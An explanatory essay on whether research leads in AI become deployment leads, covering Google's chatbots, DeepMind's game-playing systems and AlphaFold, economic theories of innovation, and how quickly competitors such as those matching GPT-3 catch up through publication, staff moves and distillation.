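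The revenue figures are even harder to compare, because most of Alphabet's income comes from advertising, a business that predates Gemini. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, is a better guide. Its revenue rose 103% in a year, an increase of about $15.6 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter. Xinhua attributes the growth to demand for AI infrastructure and services, but some of that money pays for computing, which a company can sell without inventing what its customers run on it. Search revenue grew 12%, so the harm that Google's sceptics feared from chatbots has not yet appeared there.

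Google's early research eventually helped it build leading models. Gemini uses the transformer, and two of its leaders had worked on language models at Google for many years. Fortune's 2025 article also lists Google's advantages in data, profits and its own computing infrastructure, which may have mattered more. Meta had money and an enormous audience too, but ITPro described it in early 2026 as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Google. This suggests that Google's research experience helped, although Meta also had good researchers.

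How late Google was depends on what counts as success. Gemini reached the top of Chatbot Arena about two years after ChatGPT's release and more than seven years after the transformer paper. The Gemini app reached a billion monthly users nearly four years after ChatGPT's release and almost seven years after the Meena paper. Google still doesn't have the most used chatbot app, even though its models have caught up with OpenAI's by some measures.

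## DeepMind's game-playing systems and what came of them

While Google's language researchers were building transformers and chatbots, DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, led the world in reinforcement learning. Between 2015 and 2019 its programs learned dozens of Atari games, beat a champion at Go and reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. Language models then became the centre of the industry, so DeepMind's record is a test of how much a lead in one line of research helps when a different line turns out to matter.

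### Learning Atari games from the screen

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Its only inputs were the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score.

For each action, the network estimates Q, the total future score that the player can expect after taking it. After a move, the training software compares this estimate with

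target = points just scored + γ × (highest Q on the next screen),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose the network values moving left at 5 points. The move scores nothing, but the network values the best action on the next screen at 10. If γ is 0.9, the target is 9, so training raises the estimate from 5 towards 9. Over many games, moves that lead to points several seconds later come to have high values too.

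DQN also stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely without this store. The full version beat earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, and on more than half of the 49 it performed at over 75% of the level of a professional tester. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits it with human-level play on all 49, which overstates the result. The textbook also notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

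Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that this kind of technology would lead to better products, such as a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Chatbots can now do that, but they came from research on language models.

### AlphaGo's two networks and its search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every possible game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used two neural networks to narrow the search. A policy network picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position.

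The researchers trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict 57% of the experts' moves. They then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It played 30 million games against itself, and the researchers took one position from each to train the value network. They took only one because, when they had used many positions from the same game, the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

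During a match, AlphaGo explored thousands of possible continuations. At each position in a continuation, it followed the move with the highest value of

average result so far + P ÷ (1 + N),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. (The real formula multiplies the second term by a constant.) Suppose one move has an average result of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and nine tries, which gives 0.54. Another has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and one try, which gives 0.60. The search explores the second move next, although its results so far are worse, because it has hardly been tried. At the end of each continuation, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated finish to the game. It finally played the move that the search had tried most often.

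AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

### From self-play to StarCraft

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned without human games. It was given only the rules and began with random play. A single network suggested moves and estimated the result of the game. A search used the network to look ahead, and so usually found better moves than the network alone. Training therefore adjusted the network so that its suggestions matched the search's moves and its estimates matched the final results. The better network then improved the next round of searches.

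DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate practice games for AlphaZero and 64 newer ones to train its neural network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. The same algorithm beat leading programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

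StarCraft II was harder because players can't see everything their opponents do and a program has up to 10²⁶ actions to choose from at each step. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a program that started without prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, which made it better than 84% of active players, and then had it practise in a league, where some opponents tried only to expose its weaknesses. It finished above 99.8% of active players.

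### Why games are easier than most real tasks

A game has exact rules and a clear score, and a program can practise it without limit because losing harms no one. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), of Google and DeepMind, tried to explain in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* why industry had adopted these methods much more slowly than researchers had improved them. They listed nine difficulties, including long delays between an action and its effect, conflicting or unspecified goals, and operators who want to know why the program did something. Few real systems have a good simulator, so a program often has to practise on the equipment itself, where mistakes are expensive.

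*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), describes using reinforcement learning to run the cooling plants of a university and a large commercial building. Each plant produced a reading every five minutes, or about 300 examples a day. At that rate, one plant would take more than 270 years to produce as many examples as DeepMind used for AlphaGo's value network.

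Records from the existing controller were less useful than one might expect because it had done much the same thing every time. A network trained on them often learned to ignore the controller's actions. The goal was also hard to write down, since managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but had never needed to list every rule. The researchers ended up with 59 constraints on the program's actions and 24 on sensor readings. In three-month trials at two sites, the program used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controllers. The savings were worthwhile but took a great deal of work with cooling engineers.

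### What Google put to use

Google did find uses for DeepMind's methods, mostly inside its own infrastructure.

| Use | Reported gain | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on data-centre cooling, 2016 | 40% less cooling energy | Tests in a live data centre |
| Direct control of cooling, 2018 | About 30% on average | Several Google data centres |
| Video compression with MuZero, 2022 | 4% fewer bits | Part of YouTube's live traffic |
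| Job scheduling with AlphaZero, by 2023 | Up to 19% less underused hardware | Experimental trials |
| Sorting code found by AlphaDev, by 2023 | 70% for short lists, 1.7% for very long ones | A standard C++ software library |

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports that the saving on cooling cut the data centre's overhead, the energy that goes to anything other than computing, by 15%. If a data centre used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut would save 1.8 units, or 1.6% of its total energy. At Google's size that is a lot of electricity, but it is a much smaller share than the 40% in the title.

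The 2016 system also had little in common with AlphaGo. Its networks learned from past sensor records to forecast energy use, temperature and pressure, and people carried out its recommendations. The later version controlled the equipment directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that the engineers kept it within narrower limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability.

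MuZero, the successor to the game-playing program AlphaZero, learned to predict the consequences of its actions, so nobody had to give it the rules. This seemed promising for practical work because in the real world "no-one gives us a rulebook", as David Silver, one of MuZero's developers, told the BBC (*DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*).

On YouTube, MuZero set how heavily to compress each frame of a video. If it used too much data on a quiet opening, too little would be left for a fast scene later. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) turned compression into a game with a clear score by comparing each attempt with the program's past results on the same video and counting it as a win or a loss. In tests on 3,062 short clips, files were 6.28% smaller on average for the same quality. The saving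 on live traffic was 4%, according to DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022). One of the researchers told Fortune (2022) that this was "one tiny step into the real world".

Writing faster sorting code suits these methods even better, because a computer can immediately check whether a program sorts correctly and how long it takes. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that millions of developers and companies now use AlphaDev's algorithms. This is deployment, but few of those people would know they were using DeepMind's work, and none had to choose it over a competitor's. The same is true of YouTube's viewers. Google already had these users, so the gains didn't give it a new lead in deployment.

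### AlphaFold

DeepMind did turn a research lead into a deployment lead in biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory often took a year or more.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8.

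DeepMind opened a free database of predicted protein structures in 2021 and expanded it to more than 200 million proteins a year later. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used the database by November 2025. They also cite an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures, although more productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner. Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

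AlphaFold went from winning a contest to widespread use in about two years. But DeepMind gave the predictions away, and it didn't have to win customers from an established product. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company founded in 2021, is trying to make money from the work, but new drugs take many years to test.

AlphaFold is also weak evidence that a lead in game-playing carried over. It learned mainly from protein structures that experimenters had already found, not by playing against itself, and Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that it was built on decades of their work. Its network used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and part of its training was a fill-in-the-blank exercise modelled on BERT. So DeepMind's greatest success borrowed more from Google's language research than from AlphaGo. People and experience did carry over. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo,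 and Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, are both among AlphaFold's authors.

### How soon outsiders rebuilt the systems

DeepMind's lead in Go did not last long after it published its methods. In October 2017 it described AlphaGo Zero, the first AlphaGo program to learn without human games. Less than seven months later, Facebook released its own version of the method, ELF OpenGo, with the code and the trained network. ELF OpenGo had won all 14 games it played against four leading professionals.

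Outsiders approached AlphaFold's accuracy before DeepMind had published a full account of the system. DeepMind outlined it at the CASP conference at the end of 2020, and a University of Washington team, whose programs had been the runners-up, began testing combinations of the ideas. By mid-May 2021 the team had entered its new program, RoseTTAFold, in a public blind test, and it beat every other server over the next five weeks. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* that RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. But after an initial database search, it needed only about ten minutes on one graphics card to produce the backbone of a smaller protein, whereas DeepMind had reported using several such chips for days. The two teams' papers came out on the same day in July.

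If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold to itself after the conference, someone else would have had a roughly comparable system about five months later. The outline DeepMind gave at the conference may have shortened that time. The runners-up also learned from the result that such accuracy was possible.

### The return of reinforcement learning

DeepMind's early lead may have been more valuable than this account suggests, because reinforcement learning later became central to the strongest language models. To train a reasoning model, a developer has a language model write out long attempts at a problem, checks the answers, and adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. A mathematics problem with a known answer, or a piece of code with tests, provides a clear score and allows many attempts at little expense, which is most of what makes a game easy to learn from.

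DeepMind couldn't have done this by applying AlphaZero to text in 2017. A program that starts by typing at random will almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it will almost never receive a reward to learn from, but a language model that has learned to imitate human writing will sometimes succeed. AlphaStar needed human games for much the same reason, so by 2019 DeepMind had a working example of imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

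Even so, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1. Google released an experimental reasoning version of Gemini three months later, in December 2024. DeepMind's experience with games may have helped Google follow so quickly, but DeepSeek, which had no comparable history, released R1 only a month after that.

DeepSeek also managed without two of AlphaGo's main components, the value network and tree search. It had its model write several answers to each problem and favoured those that scored above the group's average, so it didn't need a value network. Its researchers tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but couldn't get it to work well at scale, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess. The more general idea of learning from trial and error was decades older than DeepMind, and anyone could use it. OpenAI had its own experience with it from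 building a program that played the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had co-written the AlphaGo paper.

DeepMind has a better claim to have been first in mathematics. Software called a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, so proving a theorem is much like playing a game with exact rules. In July 2024, two months before o1, DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's approach to formal proofs. Together with a DeepMind program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. The early research had clearly paid off. But OpenAI caught up at the next year's Olympiad without using AlphaZero's approach. OpenAI and Google each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language.

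### Not knowing which lead will matter

In 2019, someone looking for a developer with a lead to spend on safety could reasonably have chosen DeepMind. It was ahead in reinforcement learning, and many people expected advanced AI to come from programs that learned by acting in simulated worlds. But pausing that work for a year would not have slowed OpenAI's work on language models. When reinforcement learning became important again, a developer also needed a strong language model to apply it to.

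Suppose Alder is a year ahead in one line of research and level with its competitors in three others, and each of the four is equally likely to produce the first dangerous system. Its average lead is three months, but in practice it has a one-in-four chance of having a year to spend and a three-in-four chance of having nothing. Spreading its researchers over all four lines would make it harder to lead in any of them. Chips, money and skilled staff are safer than a lead in one line of research, because a company can move them once it sees which line matters. It still has to notice in time, and Google was slow to do so with language models.

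Safety research can also outlast the line of research it began in. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a program on people's judgements about which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They developed it partly so that AI systems could follow goals that nobody could write down as a score, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred. The safety technique that DeepMind helped invent worked well outside games, and it also helped a competitor take the lead in deployment.

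## Why some research leaders fail to bring their work to market

Before Google, other companies also lost markets to competitors that used their ideas. Economists have been explaining such losses for more than sixty years. Some blame the inventor's existing business, while others say the inventor lacked something it needed, such as factories, customers or managers who understood the invention. These explanations lead to different predictions about AI.

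### Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto

The photocopier company Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in California in 1970. By 1973 its researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and they later invented Ethernet, a way of linking the computers in an office. Xerox didn't sell an office computer based on this work until 1981, when it launched the Star at more than $16,000 per workstation. Apple's engineers had visited PARC in 1979, under a deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares. In 1984 Apple launched the Macintosh, which had many similar features, for $2,495. Some of PARC's staff took other ideas with them when they left to found companies such as 3Com and Adobe.

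PARC also gave Xerox the laser printer, one of its most successful products. Gary Starkweather, a Xerox engineer in New York State, wanted to use a laser to write pages onto the drum of a copier. His managers discouraged the idea, so he moved to PARC in 1971 and built the printer there. Xerox began selling a laser printer in 1977, shortly after IBM, and laser printing brought in billions of dollars, by most accounts far more than PARC had cost.

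So the same laboratory, under the same owner and in the same decade, produced both a famous failure and a great success. Any general explanation of why research leaders fail should account for both.

### What an incumbent stands to lose

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from an old product and could replace it with a new one that would earn 120. It would gain only 20, because the new product would take the old one's sales. A newcomer with nothing to replace would gain the full 120. If developing the product costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the newcomer would develop it.

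Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow (1962) derived it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* for inventions that lower production costs. He compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry. The outsider always gains more, and if the cost reduction is large enough, the difference is exactly the monopolist's old profit.

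The replacement effect matters less as the new product's expected profit grows. If the product would earn 1,000, the incumbent gains 900 and the newcomer 1,000, so both go ahead. In Arrow's model, too, the ratio between the two gains falls steadily as the invention gets bigger. The effect may help explain why a search company would hold back a chatbot that it saw as another way to answer queries. It would give the company much less reason to hold back a system that could do most office work.

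Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Suppose instead that a newcomer is working on the same product, and that each company would earn 50 if the newcomer launched first. The incumbent then gains 70 by launching first, since it earns 120 instead of 50, while the newcomer gains only 50. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this kind of argument in 1982. It implies that an incumbent may neglect an invention for years and then hurry to launch it once a competitor appears, as Google did with Bard.

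*Product Innovation Incentives* finds another exception, for new products rather than cheaper ways of making old ones. In its model, if the new product is better, a monopolist that would sell both the old and the new product has more reason to innovate than a newcomer that would have to compete with the old one.

Arrow's theory doesn't explain Xerox's record very well. The Alto threatened copiers only if offices gave up paper, which they were slow to do. The laser printer was much closer to Xerox's existing business, and that was the invention it sold successfully.

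### Customers, factories and chips

Arrow also saw that inventors have trouble keeping their ideas secret. Using an idea in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Even a company that keeps its idea secret may not be the one best able to exploit it. Arrow expected basic research to be especially poorly rewarded, because its results are mainly useful for further research, often by other people.

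Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, explains that when imitation is easy, the profits can go to the owners of complementary assets rather than the inventor. These assets are the other things a company needs to make and sell the invention. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* sets out the same framework. How easily an inventor can keep the profits depends mostly on the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it.

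The CT scanner is a standard example. EMI, a British music and electronics company, launched the first one in the early 1970s, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, later shared a Nobel Prize. But along with the machine, hospitals needed training and repairs, which General Electric was already set up to provide. EMI left the scanner business within about eight years of the launch.

In AI, legal protection has done little to stop imitation. Google patented the transformer, and its competitors use it anyway. Google also had all the complementary assets, which in AI are chips, data centres and customers, so by Teece's theory it should have won the chatbot market from the start. The theory fits Google's later recovery better.

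OpenAI got much of its computing power from Microsoft, so a company doesn't have to own these assets. But their owners usually want something in return, such as a share of the revenue, and that can make it harder for a developer to stop selling.

Xerox fits this theory well. It already had salespeople and repair staff for large office machines, which it needed to sell big laser printers. To sell personal computers, it would have needed cheap manufacturing, retail shops, and other companies to write software.

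### Knowing what an idea is worth

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) coined the term absorptive capacity for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company's people already know, so a company does research partly to be able to use research done elsewhere.

Copying takes work even when the original is public. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites a finding by the economist Edwin Mansfield that imitators could duplicate patented inventions for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. On Cohen and Levinthal's theory, the fastest imitators should be those already working on the same problem, as the team that nearly matched AlphaFold had been. A research lead in AI may therefore last a long time against a bank or a carmaker but not against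 another frontier developer, the kind of competitor that matters for a plan to spend a lead on safety.

The theory also applies inside a company, because knowledge has to get from the researchers to the people who make and sell products. Xerox's executives had spent their careers on copiers, so they could see the use of a fast printer more easily than that of a network of personal computers.

Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to judge new work in it. A long pause in AI development would carry this risk. A pause of a few months should do little such damage, especially if the researchers move to safety work on the same models.

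### Products that look worse at first

Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) describes how well-run companies can fail by listening to their best customers. Established disk-drive makers kept increasing capacity because those customers wanted it. Smaller drives held less, so makers of large computers had little use for them, but makers of small computers wanted them. In what Christensen called disruption, new companies sold drives to these buyers and improved them until they were good enough for many of the established makers' customers too.

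The theory predicts that a leader is most vulnerable to a product its best customers would reject. ChatGPT partly fits this description, since it was an unreliable substitute for a search engine but good at drafting text, which search engines couldn't do. For today's AI leaders, the equivalent threat would be a cheap, improving model that is too weak for their most demanding customers but good enough for everyone else.

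Critics doubt that disruption is as common as Christensen suggested. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 of the cases that Christensen and a co-author had cited, and only seven fitted all four parts of the theory. The historian Jill Lepore (2014) argued that Christensen had picked convenient examples and that some of the supposedly defeated companies did well for years afterwards. The theory has also led to some poor predictions, such as Christensen's in 2007 that Apple's iPhone would have only limited success.

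Google's case doesn't fit Christensen's account neatly either. He argues that incumbents usually neglect the new product because their customers don't want it, but Google had built its own chatbots.

### How companies that went first have done

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) tested whether the first company to sell a new kind of product usually keeps the market. Earlier surveys had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average, but those surveys left out companies that had failed and let companies describe themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used books and articles, many written when each market was new. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and their main results cover 36 categories, from cameras to video games.

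| | First company to sell the product | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| No longer sold under that brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

An early leader is the company with the largest share when a market begins to grow quickly. These companies entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and five years after it in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis attribute their success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

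The comparison makes early leaders look better than it should, because Golder and Tellis chose them for having already succeeded. A company that decides to enter second has no guarantee of being the follower that succeeds. They also measured market share, not profit, and a pioneer may have made good money before it sold the business or left the market.

The results also depend on how researchers define markets. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower in copiers, nine years behind 3M, while Lieberman and Montgomery call it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Both descriptions are defensible, but if researchers define markets narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own category, and no evidence could disprove the claim that pioneers win.

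Their list of companies also helps show where pioneers lose their lead. In 29 of the 36 categories, the company that built the first working model was also the first to sell one. Most of these companies lost to a later competitor after they had brought a product to market. The list is less useful for judging laboratories like PARC, because it leaves out inventors who had an important idea but never built a working product.

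Being first can still help. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery's review that popularised the term, gives three sources of advantage: better technology, first claim on scarce resources, and customers who find it hard to switch. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. A study cited in their 2012 chapter looked at money market funds, which are easy to copy, and found that the first company in a market averaged a 29% share, the second 19% and the third 6%. Another study they cite found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

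Lieberman has since become more sceptical. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, he says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although being first is better in some circumstances. The article describes research by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, who found that pioneers do best when both the market and the technology change slowly. A later study found that Europe's pioneers in second-generation mobile phone networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

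AI changes much faster than mobile networks did, so these findings suggest going first should be worth little. ChatGPT is a partial exception, since it still has the most users of any chatbot app four years after its release. But other chatbots, including Character's, were available before it, so OpenAI was probably an early leader and not a pioneer by Golder and Tellis's definitions.

### Countries that spread a technology and countries that invent it

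The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in most industries. He found that the countries that gained most were those that spread these technologies widely, whether or not they had invented them. Germany had outstanding chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools across its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but American companies used computers in more parts of the economy. Ding largely credits training systems that produced many competent engineers.

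The reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) generally welcome this shift of attention from invention to use but raise several objections. Daniel Drezner argues that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight and that the theory leaves out politics. Ding replies that patents can provide early signs, because an unusually wide range of them will mention such a technology. David Kang thinks Japan was always too small to overtake the United States. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, and its output per person was about 85% of America's.

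Ding's claim is also narrower than the book's title suggests. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said the book tries to explain only how new technology helped Britain lead in productivity, not all of Britain's rise.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most important doubt about applying this history to AI. They ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems could adapt AI to each industry, a country would need fewer trained engineers, and AI might spread in years rather than the decades earlier technologies took.

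If AI spreads slowly, Ding's finding is mildly encouraging for a country considering a pause, because a few months' delay in frontier research would make little difference to its economy. But the finding is about productivity, and a single laboratory could build a dangerous system long before most industries had adopted AI, so a short lead could still matter for safety.

### When a research leader should lead in deployment

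These theories suggest that a research leader is likely to lead in deployment if the new product adds to its profits, competitors can't easily copy it, the company has the means to make and sell it, and its managers can judge the product's value. The table applies these conditions to three cases.

| Condition | Xerox's laser printer | Xerox's personal computer | Google's chatbots before ChatGPT |
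|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to existing profits | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, because of search advertising |
| Hard to copy | Fairly | No | No |
| Company can make and sell it | Yes | Not cheaply | Yes |
| Managers can judge its value | Eventually | No | Only partly |
| Result | Billions of dollars in sales | Competitors took the market | OpenAI took the lead |

The table illustrates the theories but can't test them, because anyone filling it in already knows how each case ended. It does suggest that no single condition is enough, since Google had the means to offer a chatbot and still lost the lead.

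Three of the four conditions have little to do with who had the idea. A company with chips, customers and willing managers can do well with someone else's research, as long as it employs people who understand it. So leading in research should modestly raise a company's chance of leading in deployment, and raise it more when the crucial knowledge is hard to copy. The engineering needed to train a very large model might be hard to copy, because a company can keep it out of its papers.

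### Whether a safety-focused company is an incumbent or an entrant

A company founded to make AI safe enters the market with no existing profits to protect, so the replacement effect gives it no reason to hold back. It usually has to rent chips and find its first customers through partners. In the UCLA article, Lieberman advises large companies to be fast followers but says that a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche within one. If he's right, a small safety-focused company can't easily let others go first without hurting its business.

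Like Google, though, such a company has a reputation to protect from the beginning. Customers buy from it partly because it is known for being careful, so a harmful release could hurt it more than it would hurt a company that nobody expected to be careful. This gives it a commercial reason for caution, but the reason is strongest for faults that customers can see. They are unlikely to notice that a model might become dangerous in some future situation.

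A successful company has profits of its own to protect. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with an emphasis on safety, now has large revenues that help pay for its research. But Arrow considered a temporary monopoly, which other companies can end with their own inventions, closer to competition than to monopoly. A leading AI developer is in much the same position. If it delays a new model to protect sales of the old one, a competitor may take those sales anyway.

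The cost of delay therefore depends on how close competitors are. Suppose Alder earns 100 a year from its current model and would earn 130 from a stronger one it has just finished. If no competitor can match the new model for a year, waiting a year costs Alder 30. If Birch is about to launch a similar model that would cut Alder's earnings from its old one to 40, waiting a year costs 90. A pause costs least for a company with a long usable lead, and each further month costs more as that lead runs out.

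## How quickly competitors catch up

A developer can spend a lead on safety only if the lead lasts as long as the safety work. OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 is a useful first case because enough time has passed for outsiders to learn when each competitor actually caught up.

### Who matched GPT-3, and when

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The table counts months from then, and some of the dates in the middle column are estimates.

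| Developer and model | Months until the model existed | Months until the developer announced it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gopher | 7 | 18 |
| Naver's HyperCLOVA | 12 at most | 12 |
| Google's PaLM | About 18 | 22 |
| Meta's OPT-175B | About 19 | 23 |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 by the end of 2020, but the public didn't hear of it for almost another year. If OpenAI had decided in May 2020 to pause until a competitor announced something better, it could have spent much of the pause behind DeepMind without knowing it.

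All these developers could read the same paper, so their speed depended on other things. DeepMind was already building larger language models when GPT-3 appeared. Google had plenty of chips but was paying less attention. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and succeeded. Its final training run cost perhaps $1.7 million, compared with about $12 million for the original, mostly because newer chips provided more computing per dollar. Universities and small independent groups hadn't managed it on their own by late 2022 because they lacked the chips and people experienced in training such large models.

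### Publication

Competitors learn from a paper which of many possible experiments worked, so they don't have to run the ones that failed. Leaving details out of the paper slows them less than one might expect. OpenAI kept GPT-3's training software private, and splitting such a large model across thousands of chips is difficult. But researchers at NVIDIA, which sells the chips, worked out how to do it and gave away their software, which Meta used for OPT. In 2022 DeepMind also published a better balance between model size and amount of training text, which cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third.

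The obvious way to close this channel is to stop publishing. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. He explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March without disclosing its size or how it was trained, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, about as long as some of the leads described below.

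Secrecy makes it harder to recruit researchers, who often care about publishing, and it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. It can also keep safety methods from other developers. A company could publish its safety research and withhold the rest, but some safety methods also improve products. For example, training on people's judgements, which began partly as safety research, helped make ChatGPT a good product.

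### Staff moves

People who leave a lab take with them knowledge that never gets into papers, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann were listed first on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were listed first on OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. All four left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which became one of its main competitors.

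In California, where both companies are based, most agreements not to work for a competitor are unenforceable, so employers rely on confidentiality agreements and high pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, so matching competitors' offers can be very expensive. A company can also tell each researcher only what they need to know. That limits what any one person can take to a new job, but it slows research, because people can't help with problems they haven't heard about.

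### Seeing that something is possible

Competitors can learn from a result without learning how anyone achieved it. Before GPT-3, a research manager who wanted to spend millions of dollars on one language model had to argue that it would be worth the money, but afterwards the manager could cite GPT-3 as evidence.

GPT-3 arrived roughly a year earlier than expected from the trend in computing. It may have brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by about six months, though it could have been as little as one month or more than a year. Interest rose most sharply some time after the paper came out, when OpenAI let outsiders use the model and they posted demonstrations on Twitter.

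A developer can keep competitors from learning what its model can do only by hiding that the model exists. It would then have no customers for the model, and rumours may spread anyway. Hiding the model also conflicts with using a pause to persuade others to stop, because a company that wants competitors or governments to take a danger seriously has to show them some evidence, from which they will also learn what the model can do.

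### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger "teacher" model pays for each answer once and can train on it as often as it likes. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a reprinted Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several cases. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages, then refined and scored it before training smaller models.

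Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation is legal and common outside China too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing systems on their models' outputs.

In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

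Both sides have an interest in their answer. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but most examples involve smaller models or particular skills, so they can't show how much it contributed to China's strongest systems. A company that used distillation heavily in its best model would have little reason to publish the details.

If followers catch up mainly through distillation, a developer that pauses can deprive them of their best source of progress by keeping its newest model private. This will delay them much less if they mostly do their own engineering.

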